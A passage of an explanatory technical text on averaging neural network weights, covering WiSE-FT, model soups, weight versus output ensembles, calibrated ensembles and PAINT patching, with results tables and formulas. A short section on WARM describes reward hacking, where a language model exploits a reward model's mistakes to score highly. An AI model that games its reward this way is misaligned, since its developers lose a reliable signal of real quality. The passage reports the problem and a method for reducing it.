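Morelli and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changes CLIP's image vectors, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two models arrange the same images in the same way. Compared with the zero-shot model, the fine-tuned model scored 0.40 and the WiSE-FT model 0.83. Averaging the two models' image vectors directly gave only 0.67, so averaging the weights stayed closer to the original. The recovery was still partial, as the WiSE-FT model kept 43% of the dictionary features that the zero-shot model used,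 compared with 19% after fine-tuning alone.

### Birds the fine-tuned model never saw

In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (October 2026), Onda, Bailey and Farrell tested interpolation when both the images and the classes are new. They fine-tuned a large CLIP-style model, DFN5B ViT-H/14, on photographs of 200 kinds of bird. They used captions containing the birds' names and trained the text encoder too, so the model could still try to name other birds. They then tested it on 348 bird classes from another dataset that were not among the 200. The table gives percent accuracy.

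| α | The 200 fine-tuned classes | The 348 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 | 91.1 | 71.6 |

Fine-tuning CLIP gained 2.2 points on the birds it covered and lost 11.4 on the others. An equal mix of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights kept the whole gain and recovered 10.7 of the 11.4 lost points. The mix with α = 0.25 beat the pretrained model on both sets.

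Onda and colleagues also tested the models on a much harder task, matching pictures of the 200 birds with descriptions that gave features such as the colors of the crown and underparts but left out the name. The pretrained model was right 34.4% of the time, the fine-tuned one 31.1%, and the equal mix 36.0%. A second model, fine-tuned on captions with both names and descriptions, showed the same pattern on both kinds of test.

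The evidence is limited to one pretrained model, one training run for each type of caption, and five values of α. Onda and colleagues present the experiment as a check on whether the losses from fine-tuning can be undone and do not claim that the result holds for interpolation in general.

### Camera traps over time

The iWildCam test evaluated a model on pictures from cameras in new places. Ecologists more often need a model that keeps working at the same camera as the seasons, vegetation and animals change. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition Over Time* (2026), Jeon, Tian and colleagues built a benchmark for this from 546 cameras. They divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days or longer, fine-tuned a model on all the labelled pictures up to a given period and tested it on the next period. The pretrained model was BioCLIP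 2, a CLIP-style model that can recognise more than 800,000 species.

On 20 representative cameras, ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%, even though the new pictures came from the same cameras. One cause is that the two most common classes make up about 71% of a typical camera's pictures, so the model sees very few examples of the rest. Jeon and colleagues raised average accuracy to 82.2% by using a loss that corrects for this imbalance and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

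They then tried interpolation on top of this improved recipe at 50 more cameras.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Improved fine-tuning | 79.8 |
| The same, interpolated with BioCLIP 2 | 83.2 |
| The same, with logits adjusted for rare species | 83.7 |
| Fine-tuned on all periods, including future ones | 87.0 |

Interpolation closed about half of the gap between the model trained on past pictures and the one also trained on later pictures. But Jeon and colleagues chose the mixing coefficient that gave the best test results, so the 3.4-point gain is an upper bound. Their options included leaving the fine-tuned model unmixed, so interpolation could not have scored worse than the fine-tuned model. The 50 cameras were also ones where fine-tuning on all periods beat the zero-shot model, so the sample leaves out the sites least suited to fine-tuning.

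The adjustment for rare species, which adds a constant to the logits of classes that were scarce or missing in training, did slightly better under the same favorable conditions. Much of the harm from fine-tuning at these cameras may therefore come from a bias against rarely seen animals, which the adjustment can correct without changing the network's weights.

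## Averaging several fine-tuned models

WiSE-FT averages the weights of a pretrained model with those of one fine-tuned copy. Developers often fine-tune the same model many times with different learning rates, training lengths and other settings, then keep the copy that does best on held-out data and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the copies' weights instead. This needs no training beyond the search the developer would have run anyway, and the resulting model soup takes no more compute to run than a single copy.

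### Uniform and greedy soups

Suppose k fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained weights and end at θ1, θ2, …, θk. The uniform soup gives them all equal shares:

θ = (θ1 + θ2 + … + θk) / k

A few bad runs can spoil this average. The greedy soup tries to leave them out:

1. Rank the models by their accuracy on held-out data from the reference distribution.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
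3. Go down the ranking, each time averaging the next model equally with those already in the soup.
4. Keep the new model if the soup's held-out accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise, leave it out.

In an invented example, models A, B and C have held-out accuracies of 80.4%, 79.9% and 79.2%.

| Candidate | Weights tested | Held-out accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80.4 | Start with A |
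| B | (A + B)/2 | 81.0 | Keep B |
| C | (A + B + C)/3 | 80.7 | Leave out C |

The final soup is (A + B)/2. The search never tests (A + C)/2, which might have been better, but it needs only one test per model. Trying every combination of 72 models would take more than 10²¹ tests.

Because the greedy soup starts with the best single model, it can't do worse than that model on the held-out data. This guarantee doesn't extend to other data, and the recipe uses no shifted data.

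### A search over 72 CLIP models

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller model than those in the last section, on ImageNet. Here θ0 is CLIP with a last layer already trained on ImageNet. They chose each run's settings at random, including a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, a length of 4 to 16 epochs and the strength of the changes made to the training images. They held back about 2% of ImageNet's training images to choose the models for the greedy soup, which ended up with five.

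| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy soup, models tried in random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |

The greedy soup beats the best single model by 0.65 points on ImageNet and by 2.9 points under distribution shift. The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under shift.

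Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) retested 70 of these models in *Model soups need only one ingredient*. The models' average accuracies under shift ranged from 36.7% to 50.7%. The most robust model roughly matched the greedy soup under shift, but scored only 78.1% on ImageNet. The uniform soup was more robust than any of the 70 models.

The uniform soup's ImageNet accuracy is lower because it includes every failed run. Wortsman and colleagues found that high learning rates could leave a loss barrier between two fine-tuned copies. The uniform soup beat the best single model on ImageNet only when all the averaged models were accurate, as with 12 fine-tuned copies of ALIGN. The greedy recipe excludes the failed runs, but it selects for ImageNet accuracy, which here made it 0.7 points less accurate than the uniform soup under distribution shift.

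### Larger models and text

The same recipe gave smaller gains on stronger models. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy followed by average accuracy under the five shifts.

| Pretrained model | Copies trained | Best on held-out data | Greedy soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 72 | 80.38 / 47.83 | 81.03 / 50.75 |
| ViT-G/14 (JFT) | 58 | 90.72 / 84.38 | 90.94 / 85.02 |
| BASIC-L | 20 | 90.83 / 85.63 | 90.98 / 86.40 |

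The ViT-G soup, which averaged 14 of the 58 copies, set an ImageNet accuracy record in 2022, narrowly beating the previous 90.88%. It significantly outperformed the best single copy on every test set except ObjectNet. Even the copy with the highest average accuracy under shift, picked using the test results, reached only 84.68% on that average.

Each ViT-G ingredient was itself an exponential moving average of the weights from one fine-tuning run. A very slow average gave the best single models, but a faster one, with a decay of 0.999, gave better soups. The slow average had probably already removed some of the noise that averaging several runs would otherwise cancel.

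The gains were less reliable on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five BERT and T5 models on four classification tasks, with 32 runs per model and task. The greedy soup beat the best single run in 10 of the 20 cases and tied in the rest. The largest improvement, from 82.7% to 84.8%, was on a test with 277 examples and amounts to about six more correct answers. These scores come from the tasks' validation sets. If the same examples were also used to choose which runs to average, the greedy soup could not have scored below the best single run, and its gains are somewhat inflated.

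Uniform soups of the text models often failed. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where guessing scores 0, the best T5-base run scored 58.8, the greedy soup 60.2 and the uniform soup 12.3. The learning rates in this search went up to 10⁻³, ten times the highest rate in the CLIP search.

### Soups compared with WiSE-FT

A soup is usually closer to the pretrained model than its ingredients are, even when θ0 isn't one of them. If k task vectors have equal length and the cosine of the angle between each pair is c, the length of their average, relative to one of them, is

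√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

Four models with c = 0.5 give 0.79, so their average is 21% closer to θ0 than the individual models are. This may explain part of a soup's robustness, since WiSE-FT also moves the weights toward θ0. But Wortsman and colleagues found that the uniform and greedy soups lay beyond the WiSE-FT curve of every individual model in their searches. Interpolating a soup with the pretrained weights further raised its accuracy under distribution shift, so the two methods can be combined.

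Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compiled figures for CLIP ViT-B/32 that show how much the starting point matters. Each cell again gives ImageNet accuracy followed by accuracy under shift.

| Model | Last layer fitted first | Zero-shot start |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 80.4 / 48.0 | 78.1 / 46.7 |
| The same model with WiSE-FT | 78.7 / 49.1 | 78.8 / 52.5 |
| Uniform soup | 79.9 / 51.4 | 79.7 / 52.0 |
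| Greedy soup | 81.0 / 50.7 | 80.4 / 50.8 |

When fine-tuning starts from a fitted last layer, both soups beat WiSE-FT on both measures. When it starts from the zero-shot classifier, WiSE-FT is slightly more robust than either soup but 0.9 to 1.6 points less accurate on ImageNet. It also needs only one training run, while the soups in that column drew on 48. The comparison favors WiSE-FT somewhat, because its α in the first column, and probably in the second, is the value that did best under distribution shift.

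### Ingredients from different tasks

The copies in a soup can be fine-tuned on different tasks. Wortsman and colleagues averaged zero-shot CLIP with six copies fine-tuned on different datasets, including ones of food, cars and textures. They kept the caption-based last layer fixed during fine-tuning, so only the rest of the network needed averaging. On CIFAR-100, which none of the copies had trained on, the soup was 6.4 points more accurate than CLIP. The soup's accuracy depended heavily on which copies it included.

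In *Model Ratatouille*, Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained network on each of several auxiliary tasks and left some other copies unchanged. They gave every copy the same last layer, which they had fitted to the target task on the original network. Then they fine-tuned all the copies on the target task and averaged their weights.

They tested this on the five domain-generalization benchmarks that Cha and colleagues used for SWAD, again with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For each benchmark, the other four were the auxiliary tasks, and every method had 20 training runs to choose from or average. The table gives percent accuracy on unseen domains.

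| Method | Average of five benchmarks | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary run | 65.6 | 50.4 |
| Best run with an auxiliary task | 65.6 | 46.7 |
| Uniform soup of ordinary runs | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| Model Ratatouille, uniform | 68.1 | 51.8 |
| Model Ratatouille, greedy | 67.9 | 49.2 |

Averaging ordinary runs accounted for 2.0 of the 2.5 points gained, and the auxiliary tasks added the other 0.5. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs, training on the unrelated auxiliary tasks lowered the accuracy of the best single run by 3.7 points. The uniform average removed this loss, so the developer didn't have to know in advance which auxiliary tasks would help.

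The greedy version did worse on TerraIncognita because it kept only a few runs, chosen for their accuracy on the training domains. As with CLIP, accuracy on reference data was a poor guide to robustness. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging a varied set of models matters more under distribution shift than on the reference distribution, where they found smaller gains.

### Averaging reward models

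Soups are also used in training language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. Distribution shift contributes to this, because the language model's answers change during training and can become unlike those the reward model learned from. People's preferences are also inconsistent, which adds errors to the reward model's training data.

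In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights. Scoring an answer then requires running only one model, whereas averaging predictions would require running all of them. In their summarization experiments, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on a single reward model. We can't tell from the win rate alone how much of this improvement came from less reward hacking and how much from a more accurate reward model.

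### Whether the ingredients should agree

Model Ratatouille suggests that a soup benefits from ingredients that differ, and Wortsman and colleagues found a geometric version of the same pattern. They measured the angle φ between the task vectors of two CLIP models:

cos φ = (τ1 · τ2) / (‖τ1‖ ‖τ2‖)

Averaging two fine-tuned models improved accuracy more when the angle between their fine-tuning directions was larger. The angle is 0° when fine-tuning moved both models' weights in the same direction, and 90° when the two directions are perpendicular. Varying the training settings made larger angles possible.

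Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They merged all 2,415 pairs of the 70 CLIP models and reported that merging worked when the angle between the two task vectors was small. Merging many of the other pairs reduced accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted data.

Wortsman and colleagues measured each merged model's gain over the mean accuracy of its two members, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured it over the accuracy of the better member. The gain over the mean is larger by half the difference between the members' accuracies. Since the individual models' accuracies range from 36.7% to 50.7% under distribution shift, the choice of baseline can change the measured gain by up to 7 points.

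Both patterns can hold for the same models. For example, suppose a model's error is its squared distance from an ideal task vector, (2, 0, 0).

| | Closely aligned pair | Less aligned pair |
|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 2) |
| Angle | 37° | 51° |
| Errors of the two models | 1 and 1 | 1 and 4 |
| Error of their average | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Improvement over the mean | 0.5 | 1.25 |
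| Improvement over the better model | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Averaging the less aligned pair gives a larger gain over the two models' mean performance because there is more error to cancel. The averaged model still does worse than the better of the two because half of the average comes from a poor model.

The baseline may therefore explain much of the conflict, but the papers also merged the models differently. Wortsman and colleagues took plain averages, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used Model Stock, which pulls each layer back towards the pretrained weights when the two task vectors point in different directions in that layer. If the task vectors are perpendicular, Model Stock returns the pretrained weights, however good a plain average would have been. This rule alone could produce a link between alignment and success.

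The two studies also chose different models. For their comparison of angles, Wortsman and colleagues left out models trained with learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and above, where barriers are common. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used nearly all the models from the search and found a few pairs whose accuracy collapsed when merged. One pair, with ImageNet accuracies of 76.2% and 76.5%, produced a merged model with 13.2% accuracy.

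The direct evidence for alignment is also weaker than the number of pairs suggests. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show the layer-by-layer alignment of only one randomly chosen successful pair and one unsuccessful pair. A better test was a soup that starts with the best model and adds others only if their task vectors are similar enough to those already included. It did about as well as the greedy soup without using held-out data to choose the additions. This shows that alignment is useful for screening out bad models, but not that the most closely aligned models make the best soup.

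Theory gives a reason to avoid models that are too far apart. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a limit on how much averaging can raise the loss ℒ:

ℒ((θ1 + θ2)/2) − ½[ℒ(θ1) + ℒ(θ2)] ≤ (L/8)‖θ1 − θ2‖²

Here L is the maximum rate at which the gradient of the loss can change. For task vectors of a given length, a larger angle between them puts the models farther apart and weakens the guarantee. But the guarantee only limits how much averaging can hurt, so we can't use it to predict which pairs will gain.

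Neither paper compared plain averages with the better member across a range of angles, which would be needed to settle the question. Model Ratatouille comes closest. On one OfficeHome domain, Ramé and colleagues looked at the average's own accuracy as well as its gain over the members' mean accuracy. The average's own accuracy was highest when about half the models had trained on an auxiliary task first. That supports averaging models that differ, though they measured difference by whether the models made the same mistakes and not by angle.

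### Soups of random seeds

Fine-tuned copies of a model vary least when they differ only in their random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and other random choices in training. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging such copies of CLIP still improved accuracy, though the gain was smaller for a model pretrained on a smaller, less varied set of images.

*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P, November 2026) found no clear benefit from averaging. It tested four copies of Laya, a text model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions, each fine-tuned with a different seed. Their uniform soup scored 92.5% on 743 held-out questions, 0.3 points above the members' mean (95% confidence interval −0.6 to +1.3) and 0.1 points below the best member.

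Their other soups did slightly better.

| Ingredients | Soups tested | Mean of members | Mean of soups | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds | 6 | 92.1 | 92.5 | +0.4 (−0.2 to +0.9) |
| Three seeds | 4 | 92.1 | 93.0 | +0.8 (0.0 to +1.6) |
| Four seeds | 1 | 92.1 | 92.5 | +0.3 (−0.6 to +1.3) |
| Two seeds, trained with altered option names | 3 | 92.6 | 93.7 | +1.1 (+0.6 to +1.7) |

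The soups in each row share members, so they are not independent tests. Khan and colleagues conclude that a soup of seeds has no drawback and no measurable benefit. The last row is an exception. The four-seed interval is also consistent with a gain of about a point, which would be larger than the greedy soup's gain on ImageNet.

The experiment provides even less evidence about robustness. On 156 support tickets written in a mixture of languages, the four-seed soup got one fewer right than the single model used for comparison. On general-knowledge questions it was 1.3 points better, but all the models scored close to chance.

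Khan and colleagues also averaged four models that had each trained on different extra data, such as long documents or questions with misleading instructions added. The four models had a mean score of 93.0% on the 743 questions, and the uniform average of their weights scored 94.3%. This 1.3-point gain is larger than that of any seed soup, which fits the idea that varied ingredients help. The angles between task vectors don't explain the larger gain, though, because task vectors measured from the released model had an average cosine of 0.41 for models trained on different data, almost the same as the 0.42 for models that differed only in their seed.

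## Averaging weights compared with averaging predictions

A model soup combines its ingredients once, before anyone runs it. An output ensemble, the older way to combine models, keeps them separate and averages their predictions. Let f(x; θ) be the logits that a network with weights θ produces for input x. For two sets of weights, the methods compute

weight average: f(x; (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1)

output average: (1 − α)f(x; θ0) + αf(x; θ1)

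Here θ0 can be the pretrained model, as in WiSE-FT, or another fine-tuned copy, as in a soup.

An output ensemble of k models takes k times the memory and compute of one model for every prediction, while a weight average takes only as much as one model. But because an output ensemble does not combine weights, its members can have different designs or start from different random weights, and a loss barrier between them does not make its predictions worse.

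Distillation can remove the extra compute needed to run an ensemble by training one model to imitate it. Wortsman and colleagues tried this with three CLIP models. The training images changed at random each time, so the researchers couldn't store the ensemble's predictions and had to run all three models at every step. Distillation took about as much compute as training the three models had, and soups still compared well with the distilled model.

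### When the two averages agree

As mentioned earlier, the two averages are identical if fine-tuning changes only the last layer. To see why, let g(x) be the vector that the unchanged earlier layers produce, and W0 and W1 the two last layers. Then

g(x) · [(1 − α)W0 + αW1] = (1 − α)g(x) · W0 + αg(x) · W1

When only the last layer is fine-tuned, averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models gives the same outputs as averaging the models' outputs. An output ensemble would therefore also reach the 75.9% accuracy under distribution shift that WiSE-FT reached in this setting.

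Wortsman and colleagues used this case to study when the averaged prediction follows the zero-shot model and when it follows the fine-tuned one. They measured each model's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest logits. The fine-tuned model had larger margins on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model had larger margins under distribution shift. A model with a larger margin has more influence on the average, so even with fixed, equal shares, the average tends to favour the model better suited to the data. When the two models disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot model's answer more often than the fine-tuned model's on every shifted test set except ImageNetV2, the one most like ImageNet.

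When all the layers change, the two averages agree only approximately, and the gap between them grows with the square of the distance between two models, as the Taylor expansion showed. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) state the same result for any number of models in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Models that make different mistakes are the most useful to combine, but they tend to lie further apart, which makes the approximation less accurate. In practice, Ramé and colleagues required only that the loss stay low along a straight line between the models, and found that the two averages still behaved alike.

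For two models, Wortsman and colleagues give the gap exactly:

output average − weight average = ∫ s(t) f″(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

Here f″(t) is the second derivative of the logits at the point a fraction t of the way from θ0 to θ1, and s(t) is the smaller of (1 − α)t and α(1 − t). Plotted against t, s is a triangle that peaks at t = α, so the gap depends most on the logits' curvature near the mixed model. In the earlier a × b × x example, with x = 1 and weights running from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), f″ is 8 everywhere. When α = 0.5, the triangle's area is 1/8, so the gap is 8 × 1/8 = 1, which matches the direct calculation.

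### A formula for the difference in loss

A gap in logits can help or hurt. To find out which, Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference in cross-entropy loss:

ℒ_soup − ℒ_ens ≈ [α(1 − α)/2] × [−d²ℒ_soup/dα² + β² × E Var(Δf)]

A positive result means the ensemble has the lower loss. The factor in front is zero at α = 0 and α = 1, where both methods return one of the original models, and reaches its maximum of 1/8 at α = 1/2.

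The first term in the second bracket is the negative of the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the two models. If the loss forms a valley between them, the curvature is positive and the term favors the soup.

The second term always favors the ensemble. For each image, Δf is the difference between the two models' logits for every class. Var(Δf) is the variance of these differences across classes, with each class weighted by the probability the soup gives it, and E averages over images. The logits are multiplied by β before softmax, and Wortsman and colleagues set β so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy.

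This term is small when the two models give similar logits or when the soup is confident. Suppose there are two classes, and the models' logits differ by +2 for one and −2 for the other. If the soup gives each class a probability of 50%, the variance is 4. If it gives one class 99%, the variance is 0.16. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the term adds 0.5 to the soup's relative loss in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

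The formula subtracts one term from the other because the loss curves along the line for two reasons. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, and the variance term measures that part of the curvature. The rest comes from the logits bending as the weights change, which is the only thing that makes a soup differ from an ensemble. If the logits were exactly linear in the weights, the two terms would cancel. The soup therefore has a lower loss than the ensemble only if the loss curves upward more than it would with linear logits, so a valley-shaped loss alone is not enough.

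Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on ImageNet and the five shifted test sets, using 21 pairs of CLIP ViT-B/32 models trained at learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and 11 values of α. When they excluded the models trained at 10⁻⁴, the approximation correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and error, and usually had the same sign as the true difference in loss. The approximation was much worse with β fixed at 1.

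The formula fits poorly at the highest learning rate because models trained at that rate end up far from the pretrained weights. The derivation assumes that the logits bend by about the same amount all along the line and that the soup and the ensemble give similar logits, and neither assumption is safe over a long distance. The formula is also more useful for explaining results than for predicting them, since calculating the curvature requires measuring the soup's loss on labelled data.

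### Accuracy and calibration

The table compares soups with output ensembles built from the same collections of fine-tuned models. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy followed by average accuracy under the five shifts.

| Models combined | Soup | Output ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, all 72 | 79.97 / 51.45 | 81.19 / 50.77 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, greedy choice | 81.03 / 50.75 | 81.90 / 49.44 |
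| ViT-G/14, greedy choice | 90.94 / 85.02 | 90.93 / 84.33 |

For CLIP, the ensembles are about a point better on ImageNet, while the soups are 0.7 to 1.3 points better under distribution shift. The first row is the cleanest comparison because the greedy searches may have picked different models for the soup and the ensemble.

For ViT-G, the two methods tie on ImageNet, and the soup is significantly better on every shifted set except ImageNetV2. The ViT-G ensemble scores 84.33% under shift, compared with 84.38% for the best single model, so averaging predictions did not improve robustness in this case.

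Random pairs from the 72 CLIP models showed the same split, but the results also depended on the learning rate. At low rates, soups and ensembles had similar, mediocre accuracy. At moderate rates, both did well. At high rates, ensembles beat soups, as expected if barriers separate the models, but both were less accurate than at moderate rates. Lowering the learning rate would therefore usually help more than ensembling models trained at a high one.

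Ensembles have a clearer advantage in calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 models that differed only in their random seed. The output ensemble was better calibrated than the individual models, but the soup was not substantially better. Calibration matters when people act on the probabilities, for example by sending uncertain cases to a doctor.

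### Features that both models learned

Weight averages have an advantage over prediction averages under distribution shift, so the two cannot be nearly the same. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, suggest that the difference comes from features that both models use. They analyse a simplified network in which one layer selects features of the input and a second turns them into logits. Suppose a model has a weight of 1 in both layers for each feature it uses and 0 for each it ignores. A feature's influence is the product of its two weights.

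| Feature used by | Sum of the outputs | Product of the summed weights |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 | (1 + 0) × (1 + 0) = 1 |
| Both models | 1×1 + 1×1 = 2 | (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4 |

Averaging instead of summing divides the middle column by 2 and the last by 4, which doesn't change the ranking of the classes. A shared feature therefore counts twice as much as an unshared one in the output average and four times as much in the weight average.

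This helps if the models share reliable features but differ in their spurious ones. For example, two models might classify a photograph of a tortoise in the sea in odd lighting. Both use the shell, which contributes 0.8 towards "tortoise" in each model. One also uses the background and the other the lighting, and each of these contributes −1. Each model therefore scores −0.2, which is wrong. Summing their outputs gives 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, which is also wrong, but summing their weights gives 3.2 − 2 = 1.2, which is right.

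The effect reverses if the models share a spurious feature. Suppose both use the background, which now contributes −0.8. One also uses the shell and the other the feet, each of which contributes 1. Summing the outputs gives 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is right, but summing the weights gives 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, which is wrong.

Lin and colleagues also derive formulas for accuracy under shift. Let each model use n_v reliable and n_s spurious features, of which the two models share m_v and m_s. In the harshest version of their setting, every spurious feature points to a random class after the shift, and accuracy rises with

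output average: 2n_v / √(2n_s + 2m_s)

weight average: (2n_v + 2m_v) / √(2n_s + 14m_s)

Shared reliable features strengthen the signal in the weight average, but shared spurious features add much more noise to it. The table gives the values of both expressions for n_v = 10 and n_s = 20.

| Shared reliable features | Shared spurious features | Output average | Weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.16 | 4.74 |
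| 5 | 5 | 2.83 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.83 | 2.10 |

Lin and colleagues also state a simpler rule that, in this harshest setting, averaging weights always beats averaging predictions if the models share any reliable feature. The last row shows that this rule conflicts with their own formulas.

No one knows whether real models share mostly reliable features. Lin and colleagues conjecture that spurious features are numerous, so two models will tend to pick up different ones, while reliable features are few and most models learn some of them.

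The test of this conjecture used CLIP and a copy of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaging weights beat averaging outputs on the five shifted versions of ImageNet, where both models should have learned the reliable features. It did no better than averaging outputs on photographs of places, cars, textures and food, where fine-tuning on ImageNet should have taught few relevant features. The result fits the conjecture, but the two groups of test sets differ in many other ways, and nobody measured which features the models shared.

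The argument also fits soups better than WiSE-FT. When Lin and colleagues expand a two-layer network around its pretrained weights, the weight average and the output average have the same pretrained output and first-order changes. They differ only in a product term, the change in one layer times the change in the other. The pretrained model's changes are zero, so combining it with the fine-tuned model adds no product terms. With α = 0.5, the output average keeps half of the fine-tuned model's product term and the weight average keeps a quarter.

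A simpler explanation for WiSE-FT may be that averaging weights undoes more of what fine-tuning changed. This would fit with what Morelli and colleagues found, that the WiSE-FT network stayed closer to zero-shot CLIP than an average of the two models' image vectors did.

### Calibrated output ensembles

The case for output ensembles is stronger when the models being combined are very different. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined a standard model, which is more accurate on the reference distribution, with a robust model, which is more accurate under shift. Their method has three steps:

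1. Divide each model's logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A larger T makes the model less confident without changing its answers.
2. Choose T separately for each model so that its average confidence on held-out reference data equals its accuracy there.
3. Average the two models' probabilities equally.

The first two steps stop an overconfident model from dominating the average. Suppose the standard model gives the right class a probability of 1% and a wrong class 99%, while the robust model gives the right class 80% and the same wrong class 20%. The right class averages 40.5%, so the combined prediction is wrong. If calibration softens the standard model's probabilities to 30% and 70%, the right class averages 55% and becomes the prediction.

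Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 11 natural shifts, including satellite images from new regions and animal classes with unfamiliar species. The robust models included zero-shot CLIP, networks with only the last layer fine-tuned, and networks trained without spurious inputs. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Reference | Under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
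| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

They also tried three datasets in which a spurious feature reverses under shift, such as one where waterbirds mostly appear over water in training and over land in the test. On these, the ensemble scored between the two models. Their published averages imply that it scored about 75%, compared with 83% for the robust models and 61% for the standard ones. Their theory predicts this result. If a spurious feature only weakens or disappears, the standard model contributes little and does no harm, but if the feature reverses, the standard model pushes the ensemble toward the wrong answer.

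Across all 14 datasets, calibration raised the ensemble's accuracy under shift from 73.1% to 74.7%. Choosing the models' shares to maximize accuracy on reference data, instead of calibrating, gave only 72.1%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from plain averaging. Wortsman and colleagues likewise found that uncalibrated output ensembles of CLIP models could ease the trade-off.

Calibrating on reference data doesn't keep a model calibrated under shift. Kumar and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the standard models was 1.6 points on reference data and 11.3 points under shift. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP, after the same kind of calibration, had an average confidence above 60% on ImageNet-A but an accuracy below 40%.

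Lin and colleagues also tried applying the idea to WiSE-FT by scaling down the fine-tuned model's last layer before averaging the weights, but accuracy under shift for CLIP ViT-B/16 stayed at 63.0%. They attribute this to the earlier layers, where the fine-tuned model's larger signals still dominate the average. Reducing the fine-tuned model's share in every layer raised accuracy to 64.1%, but they chose the share for each shifted test set using results on that same set.

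## Adding a task without losing old abilities

Most of the experiments so far test a model on one task and change the kind of data. Developers often also want to teach a model something it does badly, such as reading house numbers, without making it worse at everything else. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) call this patching, after the small fixes programmers apply to software. Their method, PAINT (patching with interpolation), uses the same formula as WiSE-FT.

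### From a poor model to a good one

PAINT has three steps:

1. Fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on the new task, keeping the last layer fixed at the caption vectors.
2. Mix the weights from before and after fine-tuning at a range of values of α.
3. Measure each mix on held-out data from the new task and from a task that the model should keep, usually ImageNet, and choose the α with the highest average accuracy.

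WiSE-FT also trains the last layer, which limits the fine-tuned model to one list of classes. PAINT keeps that layer frozen, so CLIP's text encoder can still build a classifier for any other list.

The two methods also have different goals for the mixed model. Zero-shot CLIP is already good at recognising ImageNet's objects, and WiSE-FT looks for a mix that beats both the pretrained and fine-tuned models. In patching, the pretrained model is weak on the new task, so accuracy on that task climbs from poor to good as α rises, while accuracy on the old tasks tends to drop. A mix is useful if most of the climb comes before most of the drop, even if it doesn't beat the better of the two models on any task.

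We would expect this if the error on the new task grows in proportion to the squared distance from θ1, and the error on the old task in proportion to the squared distance from θ0. If full fine-tuning gains G points on the new task and loses L points on the old one, a mix gains G(1 − (1 − α)²) and loses Lα². The halfway mix then keeps three-quarters of the gain and has only a quarter of the loss. The table shows an invented case with G = 40 and L = 10.

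| α | Gain on the new task | Loss on the old task | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17.5 | 0.6 | 16.9 |
| 0.5 | 30.0 | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| 0.8 | 38.4 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |

PAINT's rule would give α = 0.8 here, with a loss of 6.4 points on the old task, because it weights points on the two tasks equally. A developer who can't accept that loss could set a limit on it and use the largest α that stays within the limit. A limit of 2.5 points gives α = 0.5.

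### Nine tasks that CLIP did badly

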